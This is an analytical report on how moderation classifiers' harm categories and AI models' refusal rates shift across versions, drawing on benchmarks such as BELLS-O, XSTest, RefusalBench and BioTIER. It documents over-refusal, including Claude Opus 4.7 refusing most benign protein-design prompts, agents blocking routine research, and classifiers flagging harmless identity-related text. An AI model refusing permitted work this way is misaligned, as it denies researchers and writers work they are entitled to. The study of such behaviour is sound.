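Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 moderation systems from 17 developers and needed a single list of harm categories to test them all. They considered some existing lists too granular, with more than 50 categories, and others incomplete. Some were skewed, with several entries for cyberattacks but only one covering assault, drug offences and harassment. Most were also designed for training classifiers, not for testing them.

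Three of the list's eleven categories come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offences and harmful manipulation. The list omits the code's fourth risk, loss of control over AI, because a content filter cannot be tested on it. The other eight categories come from a review of older lists, including those of OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. They are harm to minors, hate speech, illegal activities, physical harm, privacy, self-harm, sexual content, and "integrity and quality", which covers things like plagiarism and spam.

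A category can widen when a benchmark borrows it. Waibl and colleagues describe the code's concern as large-scale cyber offence, but their own category covers malware, exploits and unauthorised access at any scale. This is vertical expansion, though it is reasonable in a benchmark for everyday filters, which also have to deal with small-scale hacking.

The number of categories also affects the scores. BELLS-O has 100 harmful prompts in each category, so plagiarism and spam count as much towards a classifier's detection rate as weapons of mass destruction. If a classifier catches 60% of self-harm prompts and 95% of prompts in each of the other ten categories, its average is 91.8%. If the benchmark split self-harm into three equal categories, as OpenAI does, the same classifier would average 86.9%.

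Waibl and colleagues left borderline content out of BELLS-O, their set of moderation tests. The leading classifier for user prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. These figures can identify classifiers that miss obvious harms, but a classifier could start flagging every suicide scene in fiction without lowering its score. A benchmark for drift would need to include such borderline cases.

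### Two lists through their versions

OpenAI's early taxonomy, which Markov and colleagues published in 2022, covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with subcategories for some of the worst cases, such as sexual content about minors. OpenAI now lists 13 categories for its moderation service. Some of the growth comes from splitting categories, as self-harm accounts for three of the 13 and threatening harassment is separate from other harassment.

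The clearest horizontal expansion is OpenAI's addition of two categories for advice on illegal acts, one for acts that involve violence or weapons and one for other acts, such as "how to shoplift". *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) audited an older version of OpenAI's moderation service in 2024. At that time, Google, Anthropic and Meta had categories for weapons, drugs or other illegal activity, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI added its two categories in September 2024, when it released its current moderation model for text and images. It has kept all five of the original harms.

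The wording on self-harm also seems to have widened. The 2022 taxonomy covered graphic descriptions and expressions of support, while the current entry covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, whether or not it is graphic. But the taxonomy was written for labellers and the current entry is a one-line description for developers, so what OpenAI flags may not have changed.

Meta's Llama Guard, a family of classifiers that anyone can download, has changed more. The table gives its main versions.

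| Version | Released | Categories | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 6 | Violence and hate share a category |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 | Categories follow the MLCommons hazard list |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | July 2024 | 14 | Adds defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | September 2024 | 13 | Omits code interpreter abuse |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 14 | Same categories as Llama Guard 3 (8B) |

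The model page *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024) describes the model's 11 categories as aligned with MLCommons, and Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the 14 categories similarly. When Meta switched to the MLCommons-aligned categories in 2024, it separated violent crimes from hate but moved drugs and most gun offences, which used to have their own headings, under non-violent crimes. It also added harms such as privacy breaches, intellectual property violations, and specialised financial, medical or legal advice.

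The new categories greatly change what Llama Guard flags. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on 257,210 sentences from the web that had passed four older filters for slurs, sexual words and toxic language. Intellectual property and privacy, neither of which was a category in the first Llama Guard, accounted for 68.6% of the flags. The share would be lower in unfiltered text, because the older filters had already removed many sentences that Llama Guard would have flagged for sex or hate.

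MLCommons has since narrowed its list. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* refers to an MLCommons taxonomy of 13 hazards, but Egal and Taskin found only 12 in the consortium's later benchmark, AILuminate 1.0, which has no category for elections. Llama Guard 4 came out after AILuminate but kept the elections category. Companies that copied a shared list may keep using a category after the organisation behind the list drops it.

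### One suicide scene under three definitions

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a widower kills himself. Llama Guard's self-harm category covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm, so the scene is allowed if it does none of these. OpenAI's category covers any depiction of self-harm, including this scene. Microsoft rates content by severity, so whether the scene is blocked depends on which levels the customer blocks. The table applies the published wording to three versions of the scene, though a trained classifier might decide differently.

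| The scene | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the death without graphic detail | Allowed | Flagged as a depiction | Level 2 |
| Describes the body in graphic detail | Allowed | Flagged as a depiction and as graphic violence | Level 3 or 4 |
| Explains a working method in detail | Flagged for enabling self-harm | Flagged as instructions | Level 6 |

The two definitions differ on depictions of self-harm but match on instructions for it. A developer who replaced Llama Guard with OpenAI's service and blocked everything it flagged would therefore apply a broader self-harm category to novelists, even if the app's own policy stayed the same. OpenAI advises against this use and tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

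The result can also depend on whether the classifier checks the request or the finished scene. The novelist's request mentions a suicide but does not depict one, so under OpenAI's definition the request might pass and the scene might not. If the widower leaves a first-person note, the classifier could also mistake it for a user's stated intent.

### How lists are inherited

Meta's use of the MLCommons headings is the best-documented case of inheritance, but there are others. SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark with 66 categories, came with MD-Judge, a classifier trained on the same categories. According to NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for one of its content safety models, the training prompt contained the category list from the company's Aegis 2.0 dataset. In both cases, a list written for a dataset or a test became a classifier's working definition of harm.

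Organisations also reuse each other's labelled examples. Waibl and colleagues took some of their test prompts from the data that OpenAI released with its early classifier, after checking that the prompts fitted their own categories, so OpenAI's judgements from 2022 now help to grade other companies' products. Two of the older filters that Stranisci and colleagues studied have a similar history. Dolma, which developers use to clean training data, was trained on online comments that Google's Jigsaw unit collected and had people label for toxicity. The other is stock photo company Shutterstock's list of sexual words, which Google researchers used to exclude web pages from a widely used training set.

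People can lose track of where a category came from. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* attributes all 14 categories to MLCommons, although Meta added the one for code interpreter abuse, such as attempts to escape the restricted environment where a model runs code. A developer who relied on that page would mistake Meta's category for an industry standard. Stranisci and colleagues trace the whole list to Meta's usage policy, whereas Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, trace it to MLCommons. The documentation for Llama Guard 2 and 3 supports Chance and Chang.

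The sources document the borrowing of headings and examples fairly well, but they do not show a developer moving its own refusal boundary to match a benchmark. In principle, if a benchmark borrowed one company's categories and other developers trained their models to do well on it, all of their models could eventually refuse the same things.

Classifiers also disagree considerably. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but Llama Guard's agreement was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Some disagreement is expected because the three classifiers use different category lists. Comparing classifiers from different companies that use the same list would be a better test of inheritance.

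### When a category reaches permitted speech

A classifier can apply a category more broadly than its definition allows if it associates a group of people with a kind of harm. In their 2024 audit, Proebsting and colleagues ran about 568,000 texts through Llama Guard and moderation tools from OpenAI, Google, Jigsaw and Anthropic. They compared the false positive rate for each of nine identity groups with the overall rate.

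On a set of mostly film and television plots, Anthropic's tool wrongly flagged about 25% of texts about men, compared with 8% of all texts. OpenAI's tool flagged texts about men at about five times its overall rate of 3%. All five tools treated acceptable text about non-Christian religions more harshly than other text.

The reasons for the flags often matched stereotypes. The tools were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation (gay or straight) as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. These patterns may not show up in an overall false positive rate. After adjusting for other features of the texts, Proebsting and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool and Llama Guard were slightly less likely to wrongly flag text about disability than other text, even though they more often linked it to self-harm.

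Some of these "false positives" were correct under the category definitions. Proebsting and colleagues counted a plot as acceptable if the film was rated suitable for 13-year-olds, but many such films include shootings, and OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death or injury. In those cases, the classifier applied a category too broad for storytelling. The associations with disability and religion are harder to explain this way.

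Training can reduce false flags on sentences that mention identity groups. OpenAI had trained its classifier on template sentences in which only the identity term changes. When Proebsting and colleagues tested similar sentences, the classifier wrongly flagged almost none of those about most groups, but it still flagged sentences about gay people at 3.6 times the overall rate.

Newer audits have found similar patterns in other classifiers. Stranisci and colleagues tested three classifiers on web sentences that mention particular groups. The table shows the share of sentences each one flagged.

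| Classifier | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The differences are large, but not all of them are errors. At least one older filter had already flagged every sentence in this comparison, and web pages that mention women or transgender people may include more pornography. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences to decide which should be removed from training data, and they would have kept 91.3% of those the classifiers flagged. They were not judging whether a sentence met a classifier's definition, and the sample contained extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 91.3% does not estimate how often the classifiers are wrong in general.

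Chance and Chang compared classifiers with their stated definitions more directly. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics, and a friendly use does neither. But it often flagged reclaimed uses, nearly always as hate, and most often for the slurs against Black people and gay men. WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use.

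The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. The human judges were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while Llama Guard and WildGuard received only the text. In addition, WildGuard was built to check chatbot conversations rather than social media posts.

ShieldGemma takes its policy as part of the prompt, which let Chance and Chang add a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation then fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. It identified reclaimed uses much better overall, mainly because it had become more lenient towards both. A company that narrows its hate category in this way would block fewer reclaimed uses of slurs but would probably miss more abuse.

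## Refusal tests repeated on successive models

To track refusals over time, researchers give the same prompts to successive versions of a model and record which answers change. A single audit can show that a classifier blocks too much, but not whether it blocks more than it used to. Because the prompts stay fixed, a rise in refusals cannot come from users asking about different things. The design resembles the studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM.

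A useful test set needs both permitted and prohibited prompts. If a newer version refuses more of the permitted ones, the harm category has widened in practice. If it refuses fewer of the prohibited ones, either the category has contracted or the safeguards have become worse at applying it. However, the same prompt can carry more risk with a stronger model. Such a model may give a more useful answer to a question about viruses, so its developer may have good reason to make it refuse a question that an older version answered.

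### XSTest and OR-Bench

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023 to measure how often chatbots refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), it has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) cites a safe prompt about how to "kill a process", meaning to stop a computer program. An unsafe prompt uses similar wording for a harmful purpose, so a model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse both.

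OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in OR-Bench's tests of 32 models, the more safety-aligned ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public test sets, including XSTest and OR-Bench. The classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated, meaning that the models refused very few of the prompts. Such a test can still detect a category that widens, but it can barely register one that narrows. The prompts have also been public for years, so developers may have trained on them. XSTest remains useful for research models. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* trained a model to give fixed refusals, and on XSTest that model refused 9.2%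 of the safe prompts and only 76% of the unsafe ones.

The grading method can create the appearance of drift. Early tests often searched answers for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". If a newer model explains itself politely and points the user elsewhere, this search may miss the refusal, making refusals appear to have fallen. The researchers who trained one such model avoided this by having GPT-4o read each answer and instructing it to count a polite redirection as a refusal.

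### How RefusalBench works

Weidener and colleagues built a harder test for biology. Some researchers in the field now let a language model run a chain of protein-design tools, and a refusal at any step stops the chain. The test has 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. The prompts in each triple ask for the same kind of work on different proteins, so a difference in refusals should reflect the protein, not the task.

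| Tier | How they assigned it | Target in one triple |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Human protein with no biosecurity flag | EGFR, a target of cancer drugs |
| Borderline | From an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory, or from a priority pathogen of the World Health Organization | A protein from the tuberculosis bacterium |
| Dual-use | A toxin, or from an organism that US law controls or that requires maximum containment | A staphylococcal toxin |

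"Dual-use" means the work could serve good or harmful ends. In this triple, the user wants a new protein that binds tightly to the target, along with a method for designing it and for checking that it binds to little else.

In May 2026, 19 models each received every prompt five times, with a one-line instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant. Three language models graded most of the answers by majority vote. One of the three came from NVIDIA, so a separate pair of judges graded NVIDIA's own model. The share of prompts refused ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

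They also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Any well-aligned model should refuse nearly all of these. All four Claude models refused every time, while Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1% of the time.

### Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

The panel included three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

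| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts, counting a prompt as refused if the model refused it in at least three of five trials. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, of which 21 were benign and 2 borderline. If Opus 4.7 were as strict as the earlier two and the prompts were independent, the chance of all 23 changes going in the same direction would be about 1 in 4 million. The prompts share templates, so they are not fully independent, but chance is still a very poor explanation.

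Most of the new refusals concerned protein design. Eight were for proteins that bind to a human target and five were for proteins designed from scratch. This is vertical expansion, because a block on dangerous biology came to cover much less dangerous requests.

Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine, combines the two error rates in one number:

J = detection rate − false positive rate

The score is a model's refusal rate on prohibited requests minus its refusal rate on permitted ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses every prohibited request and no permitted one, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate, however strict it is. If we treat the dual-use prompts as prohibited and the benign ones as permitted, Opus 4.5 scores 1.000 − 0.329 = 0.671 and Opus 4.7 scores 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234, which is 65% lower. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything and scored 0.038. xAI's Grok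 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

In the comparison of Opus versions, J gives no information beyond the false positive rate, because detection was already at 100%. J also weights misses and false flags equally, which a company that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false flag would reject. Even that company would gain nothing from Opus 4.7's extra refusals on these prompts, though it might benefit if Opus 4.7 stops disguised requests that Opus 4.6 lets through. Weidener and colleagues did not test disguised requests.

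The paper varies slightly in how it defines a refusal, and it once gives Opus 4.7's benign rate as 78.3% instead of 76.6%. That 1.7-point difference is trivial compared with a rise of 44 percentage points.

### Whether the new refusals were mistakes

The labels do not affect the finding that Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, but they determine whether those refusals count as errors. Weidener and colleagues assigned the tiers by the protein's identity, not the user's purpose. They acknowledge that their dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. Some of the refusals behind the 100% detection rate may therefore be over-refusals. For the borderline tier, they accept that only independent experts could judge which refusals were right.

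The benign label is also open to dispute. Anthropic listed molecular design as dual-use in describing the safeguards on its later model Fable 5, and did not exempt work on human proteins. By that standard, some of the 21 prompts labeled benign would fall under the block. However, Fable 5 is more capable, and Anthropic's public usage policy does not prohibit designing a cancer drug.

Changing the set of prohibited prompts can completely change the models' ranking. The table compares J on the dual-use prompts with J on the 15 openly harmful ones.

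| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

Gemini does poorly if models should refuse ambiguous research requests, but very well if they should refuse only open requests for harm. It also gave partial, hedged answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts, which a count of refusals treats the same as full answers. If a later version of a model hedged where an earlier one refused, the count would overstate how much its boundary had relaxed.

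All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their paper treats refusals largely as a burden on researchers who automate protein design. That interest could have influenced their choice of prompts and labels. It is less likely to have distorted the counts, because they fixed the prompts before testing any model and published their code and all the prompts except the openly harmful ones.

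Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), whose main concern is misuse, obtained a similar result in *BioTIER*. They tested 52 models for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Opus 4.7 refused 21.3% of the prompts it should have answered, whereas most of Anthropic's other heavily safeguarded models refused between 10.6% and 13.7%. On the prompts it should have refused, Opus 4.7 scored 95.5%, barely above the 94.1% for Opus 4.6. Several AI firms helped fund BioTIER, but Marshall and colleagues report that funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis.

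Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more permitted prompts than any other model in BioTIER, but in RefusalBench it was no stricter than Opus 4.5. Many of BioTIER's permitted prompts are general questions close to a dangerous subject, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, while RefusalBench's prompts are requests for design work. A model can therefore be unusually strict on one kind of harmless request without being so on others.

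Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7's abilities relevant to biological risk to be effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6's, so a more dangerous model does not obviously explain the tightening. Anthropic may have wanted more protection against users who disguise their purpose, but neither benchmark measures that protection.

The tightening partly reversed with the next version. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard shows that Opus 4.8, tested on 29 May 2026, refused 57% of the benign prompts and still refused every dual-use one, for a J of 0.43. It was still much stricter than Opus 4.6. Two of the three judges had changed by then because the original models were no longer available, but this probably matters little, since most Claude refusals in this research never reached a judge. In late November the leaderboard listed no newer Claude model, so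 it does not show whether the reversal continued.

### A filter in front of the model

Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates to Anthropic's access path, meaning everything between the customer's request and the answer, including any classifier. After they adjusted for task and tier, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78 times, because the estimate is based on only four Claude models.

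Their best evidence for a filter is that every Claude refusal of the 15 openly harmful prompts came back as a filtered response rather than in the model's own words. They also interpret the fact that 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals in the main test carried the same reason, "safety policy", as a sign of standard templates. But they assigned that reason automatically to filtered responses, so its uniformity partly reflects their own coding rule.

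In a more informative follow-up test, five models received 36 of the prompts under four system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model. With a system prompt that said to refuse when in doubt, the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from zero to 86.7%. Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the benign prompts, the same share as under the original instruction, although it could have refused many more. A classifier largely unaffected by the developer's instructions would produce this result.

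When another system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Sonnet's refusals of benign prompts rose to 61.7%. Instructions therefore did have some effect, though the increase would surprise most researchers. The prompt gave only a written assurance, not formal approval, and a customer in one of Anthropic's verification programmes might have received different answers.

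If a shared filter determined most of the results, that would also explain why Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts, since two separately trained models would normally differ on at least a few borderline cases. The jump at Opus 4.7 could then mean that Anthropic changed the filter or its settings for the new model.

Weidener and colleagues tested all three versions in May 2026, so they compared what Anthropic served under the three names that month and did not observe how Opus 4.5 behaved at release. If Anthropic had tightened the safeguards on both older versions between their release and the test, the comparison would not detect it.

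### Newer models that refused less

Refusals on biology at one company are weak evidence about refusals in general. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of models from four developers. Twenty-six professional red teamers, people who try to get round a model's safeguards, wrote 726 prompts aimed at illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text alone and half combined text with an image. Annotators who did not know which model had produced an answer rated its harm from 1 to 5 and marked outright refusals.

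| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Outright refusals | Reported overall change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Substantially fewer | Up 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Substantially fewer | Up 10% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | Slightly fewer | Down 7% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | More | Down 5% |

The two largest changes were drops in refusals, contrary to any general tendency for newer models to refuse more, but they do not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic narrowed a harm category. Every prompt was designed to draw out a harmful answer, so a model that refuses less may be more vulnerable to such prompts, and the rise in harmful answers supports that reading. A newer model may also give a safe answer where an older one declined. Mistral's newer model, for example, refused slightly less and also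 produced fewer harmful answers.

The set contains no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate or J. The results would look much the same whether a company had made its model less likely to refuse harmless requests, worse at detecting harmful ones, or both.

The sizes of the changes are also doubtful. Ford and colleagues report that harmful answers to text-only prompts fell by 4% between the two GPT models, but the rates they give show a rise, from 4.3% for the older model to 26.2% for the newer. Seventeen annotators rated the first generation and 12 the second, which could have shifted the ratings slightly. Ford and colleagues recommend repeated testing of this kind, and they work for Appen, which sells human labelling and testing to AI developers. The counts of outright refusals are probably more reliable than the harm ratings, because a flat refusal is easier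 to recognise than a moderately harmful answer.

These results are compatible with those for Claude Opus, because the Sonnet models came earlier and were tested with prompts about other harms. A company can block more in biology while its models refuse less in other subjects, and a single refusal rate averaged across all subjects would hide both changes.

### Changes under the same model name

Comparing versions assumes that each version stays the same. Marshall and colleagues checked this by retesting four models on 2 July 2026 with identical prompts and grading. They had first tested Opus 4.8 on 28 May and the other three on 11 or 12 May. They ran every prompt ten times.

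| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

The table covers the 398 prompts that a model should refuse. Refusal rates for three of the four models changed substantially in about seven weeks, though the models' names stayed the same, and the rates did not all move in the same direction. The rate for Opus 4.8 held steady, but over a shorter interval. The changes were spread across many biological subjects and mostly went in one direction within each model, so a few erratic prompts do not explain them.

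On the 144 prompts that a model should answer, all four models stayed within about 2 percentage points of their May results. Gemini's detection rate therefore rose by about 28 points while its false positive rate rose by at most about 2, which raises its J by roughly 0.26 or more. This is almost the reverse of the change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, and it suggests that a developer can tighten a safeguard without making the model refuse many more ordinary biology questions. But most models answered over 98% of BioTIER's permitted prompts, so the set may be too easy to show whether models have started to over-refuse professional research questions.

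The falls in refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and Grok count as failures under SecureBio's labels, but a scientist might see some of them as corrections. Of the 398 prompts, 149 concern research that SecureBio would open to verified scientists, and one is only a question about how to isolate a virus from bat droppings. Marshall and colleagues argue that the general public should not get answers to these prompts, but this is a policy judgement, which a refusal test cannot confirm.

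SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores can change from one day to the next, and treats this as evidence that developers are modifying safeguards around their models. The evidence is strongest for Gemini. None of its refusals in May came from the API, the interface through which developers use the model, but almost all of them did in July. Google had evidently begun to stop requests at a stage separate from the model. The test is much less informative about OpenAI and xAI, whose models could have become more permissive through a looser filter or further training under the same name.

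These re-runs weaken any comparison between models tested in different months. BioTIER's first tests ran from April to June, so a developer could have changed its safeguards between one model's test and the next. A researcher therefore needs the test date as well as the model name to identify what was tested.

### Blocks and written refusals

Gemini's case was clear because Marshall and colleagues recorded how each refusal occurred. They first checked whether the API reported stopping the answer. If it did not, three language models assessed whether the text contained what the user had asked for. The researchers counted a warning followed by a full answer as an answer, and general remarks in place of the requested details as a refusal.

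Counting only one kind of refusal can badly understate how often users get no answer. In July, Gemini wrote almost no refusals, although in total it refused far more than in May. A tester who counted only written refusals might have concluded that the model had become more permissive. Jordan also logged classifier blocks separately from the refusals that models wrote.

When the API gives no reason for a refusal, timing can help show which stage produced it. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as an agent that carries out analysis with software tools. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost at once, which suggests that a classifier had rejected the request before the model began. On other biology tasks, most came after the model had started work, typically after it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (word fragments). Something in the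 work itself, perhaps a technical term in a data file, had set off these later refusals, and a test of single questions would miss them.

Refusal rates also depend on the harness, the program that passes instructions and tools to an agent. On one set of analysis tasks, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on tasks outside biosecurity. A researcher who changed both the model and the harness between two tests could mistake the effect of the harness for drift.

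Agents can refuse harmless work more often than dangerous work, which makes J negative. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that contain a biosecurity threat. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62% on the threats. Marshall and colleagues explain that the threats are concealed, so an agent that reacts to alarming words may stop a routine virology task and miss a threat phrased in ordinary language.

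Some systems divert a request to another model instead of blocking or refusing it. Anthropic, for example, diverts some biology questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which may answer them. A tester who looks only for refusals would wrongly record those answers as Fable 5's, and could miss most of the narrowing that Anthropic reported in August 2026.

### Definition, threshold or training

Suppose a classifier scores a request to redesign a human enzyme at 0.4 and blocks anything above 0.5. The table shows four changes that would each stop the user from getting an answer. The figures are invented.

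| What the company does | New score | New threshold | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the threshold | 0.4 | 0.3 | Block |
| Adds enzyme design to the definition, relabels examples and retrains the classifier | 0.6 | 0.5 | Block |
| Keeps the definition but retrains on new examples, which happen to raise the score | 0.6 | 0.5 | Block |
| Trains the main model to decline | 0.4 | 0.5 | Written refusal |

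A repeated test detects all four. A tester who has recorded the source of each refusal can distinguish the last from the others. The first three look the same from outside, although only the second involves a decision to change what the harm category means.

Lowering a threshold can only add blocks, whereas retraining usually adds some blocks and removes others. The 23 new refusals and no reversals at Opus 4.7 fit a lower threshold and an added rule about protein design equally well, because either change would add blocks without removing any. If Anthropic released the classifier's scores, researchers could check whether the 23 prompts had scored just below the old threshold, as a lower threshold would require.

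Ford and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study, since testing through an API does not reveal training data, training methods or moderation layers. An outsider can find out which prompts got different responses, in which direction the responses changed, and between which two tests the change happened. Finding the cause requires information from the company. Anthropic provided an unusual amount when it narrowed Fable 5's biology block, but it did not say whether it also changed the threshold.

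## What users meet in deployed systems

A fixed test measures how a model answers prompts that a researcher chose, but not how often ordinary users encounter refusals or what they do next. Researchers have studied these questions through public complaints and logs of real conversations, and Anthropic has published some figures on how people use Claude.

### Complaints on Reddit

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched Reddit for posts about harm from AI. They used a sample of posts from May and June 2026 to choose the 1,000 forums where such complaints were most common. They then collected 5.7 million posts written in those forums since January 2025, leaving out comments and posts under 50 words. They used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to screen each post and select those that seemed to describe a harm or worry involving AI, which left 575,000. They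 also used it to sort the complaints into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and a post could have several labels.

Gemini classified 24,513 posts, about 4% of those it selected, as complaints about false-positive moderation. In these posts, users complained that a filter or safety rule had blocked something harmless, such as creative writing or an educational question. It classified 22,796 posts under a lack of human recourse, where people could not reach anyone able to resolve a dispute, and 19,690 under wrongful account bans. A post can appear in more than one group, so adding the figures would count some posts twice.

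The counts are approximate. Two researchers checked 100 of Gemini's decisions and found that 30% of the posts it had selected did not describe an AI harm. In a separate check of 60 posts, 89% of the category labels were right, although the researchers initially agreed with each other on only 72% of the posts.

A post about false-positive moderation also records only its author's opinion that the request was harmless. Rowe and colleagues did not compare the requests with any company's policy, so some of the 24,513 posts probably complain about correct refusals. Others may not be about chatbots, because the study counted any automated decision-making as AI, which could include a social network's filters.

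These figures come from Reddit, whose users tend to be younger, male, American and highly educated. The study's filter excluded general complaints about account access, so the study may undercount bans. It also misses people who rephrased a refused question or gave up, and never posted about it.

A smaller study gives more detail about what people were trying to do. For a paper at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago read the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than 1,000 Reddit posts about moderation in such tools. Fiction writers complained that filters blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists complained that ambiguous words triggered the filters. Users generally thought the tools blocked obvious abuse well, such as explicit images and scams.

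Some blocks on violent fiction may have followed the policy in force, as they would have under Anthropic's old ban on depicting graphic violence. A novelist would probably complain whether or not the policy required the block.

The 14 policies mostly explained what they prohibited, but the companies scattered the guidance across terms of service, FAQs and support pages. Few explained exactly how to appeal, and users described appeals as very slow. One user was so "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" that they ended up not using the tool. Someone who reacts this way gets no new refusals to complain about, even if the filter is as strict as before.

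Some users reported that the same request was sometimes blocked and sometimes not, apparently depending on chance or on which account they used. Chance is plausible because chatbots choose their words partly at random.

### Whether users carry on after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness as a natural experiment. If a model refuses a prompt in one conversation and answers it in another, the refusal probably caused any difference in what the users do next.

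The conversations came from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors could try different models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. Kireyev kept only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, because refusals are concentrated there. Kireyev used a language model to classify whether the first answer was a refusal, and measured whether the user sent another message.

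One prompt asked for the synopsis of an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which a character hypnotises her cousin. It appeared word for word in 10 conversations with one version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused 9 times and answered once. In one of the refused conversations, the user sent nothing more. Kireyev's statistical model estimated that this user would have had a 29% chance of continuing after an answer. Averaging such comparisons over all the refused conversations gives the effect of a refusal:

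τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

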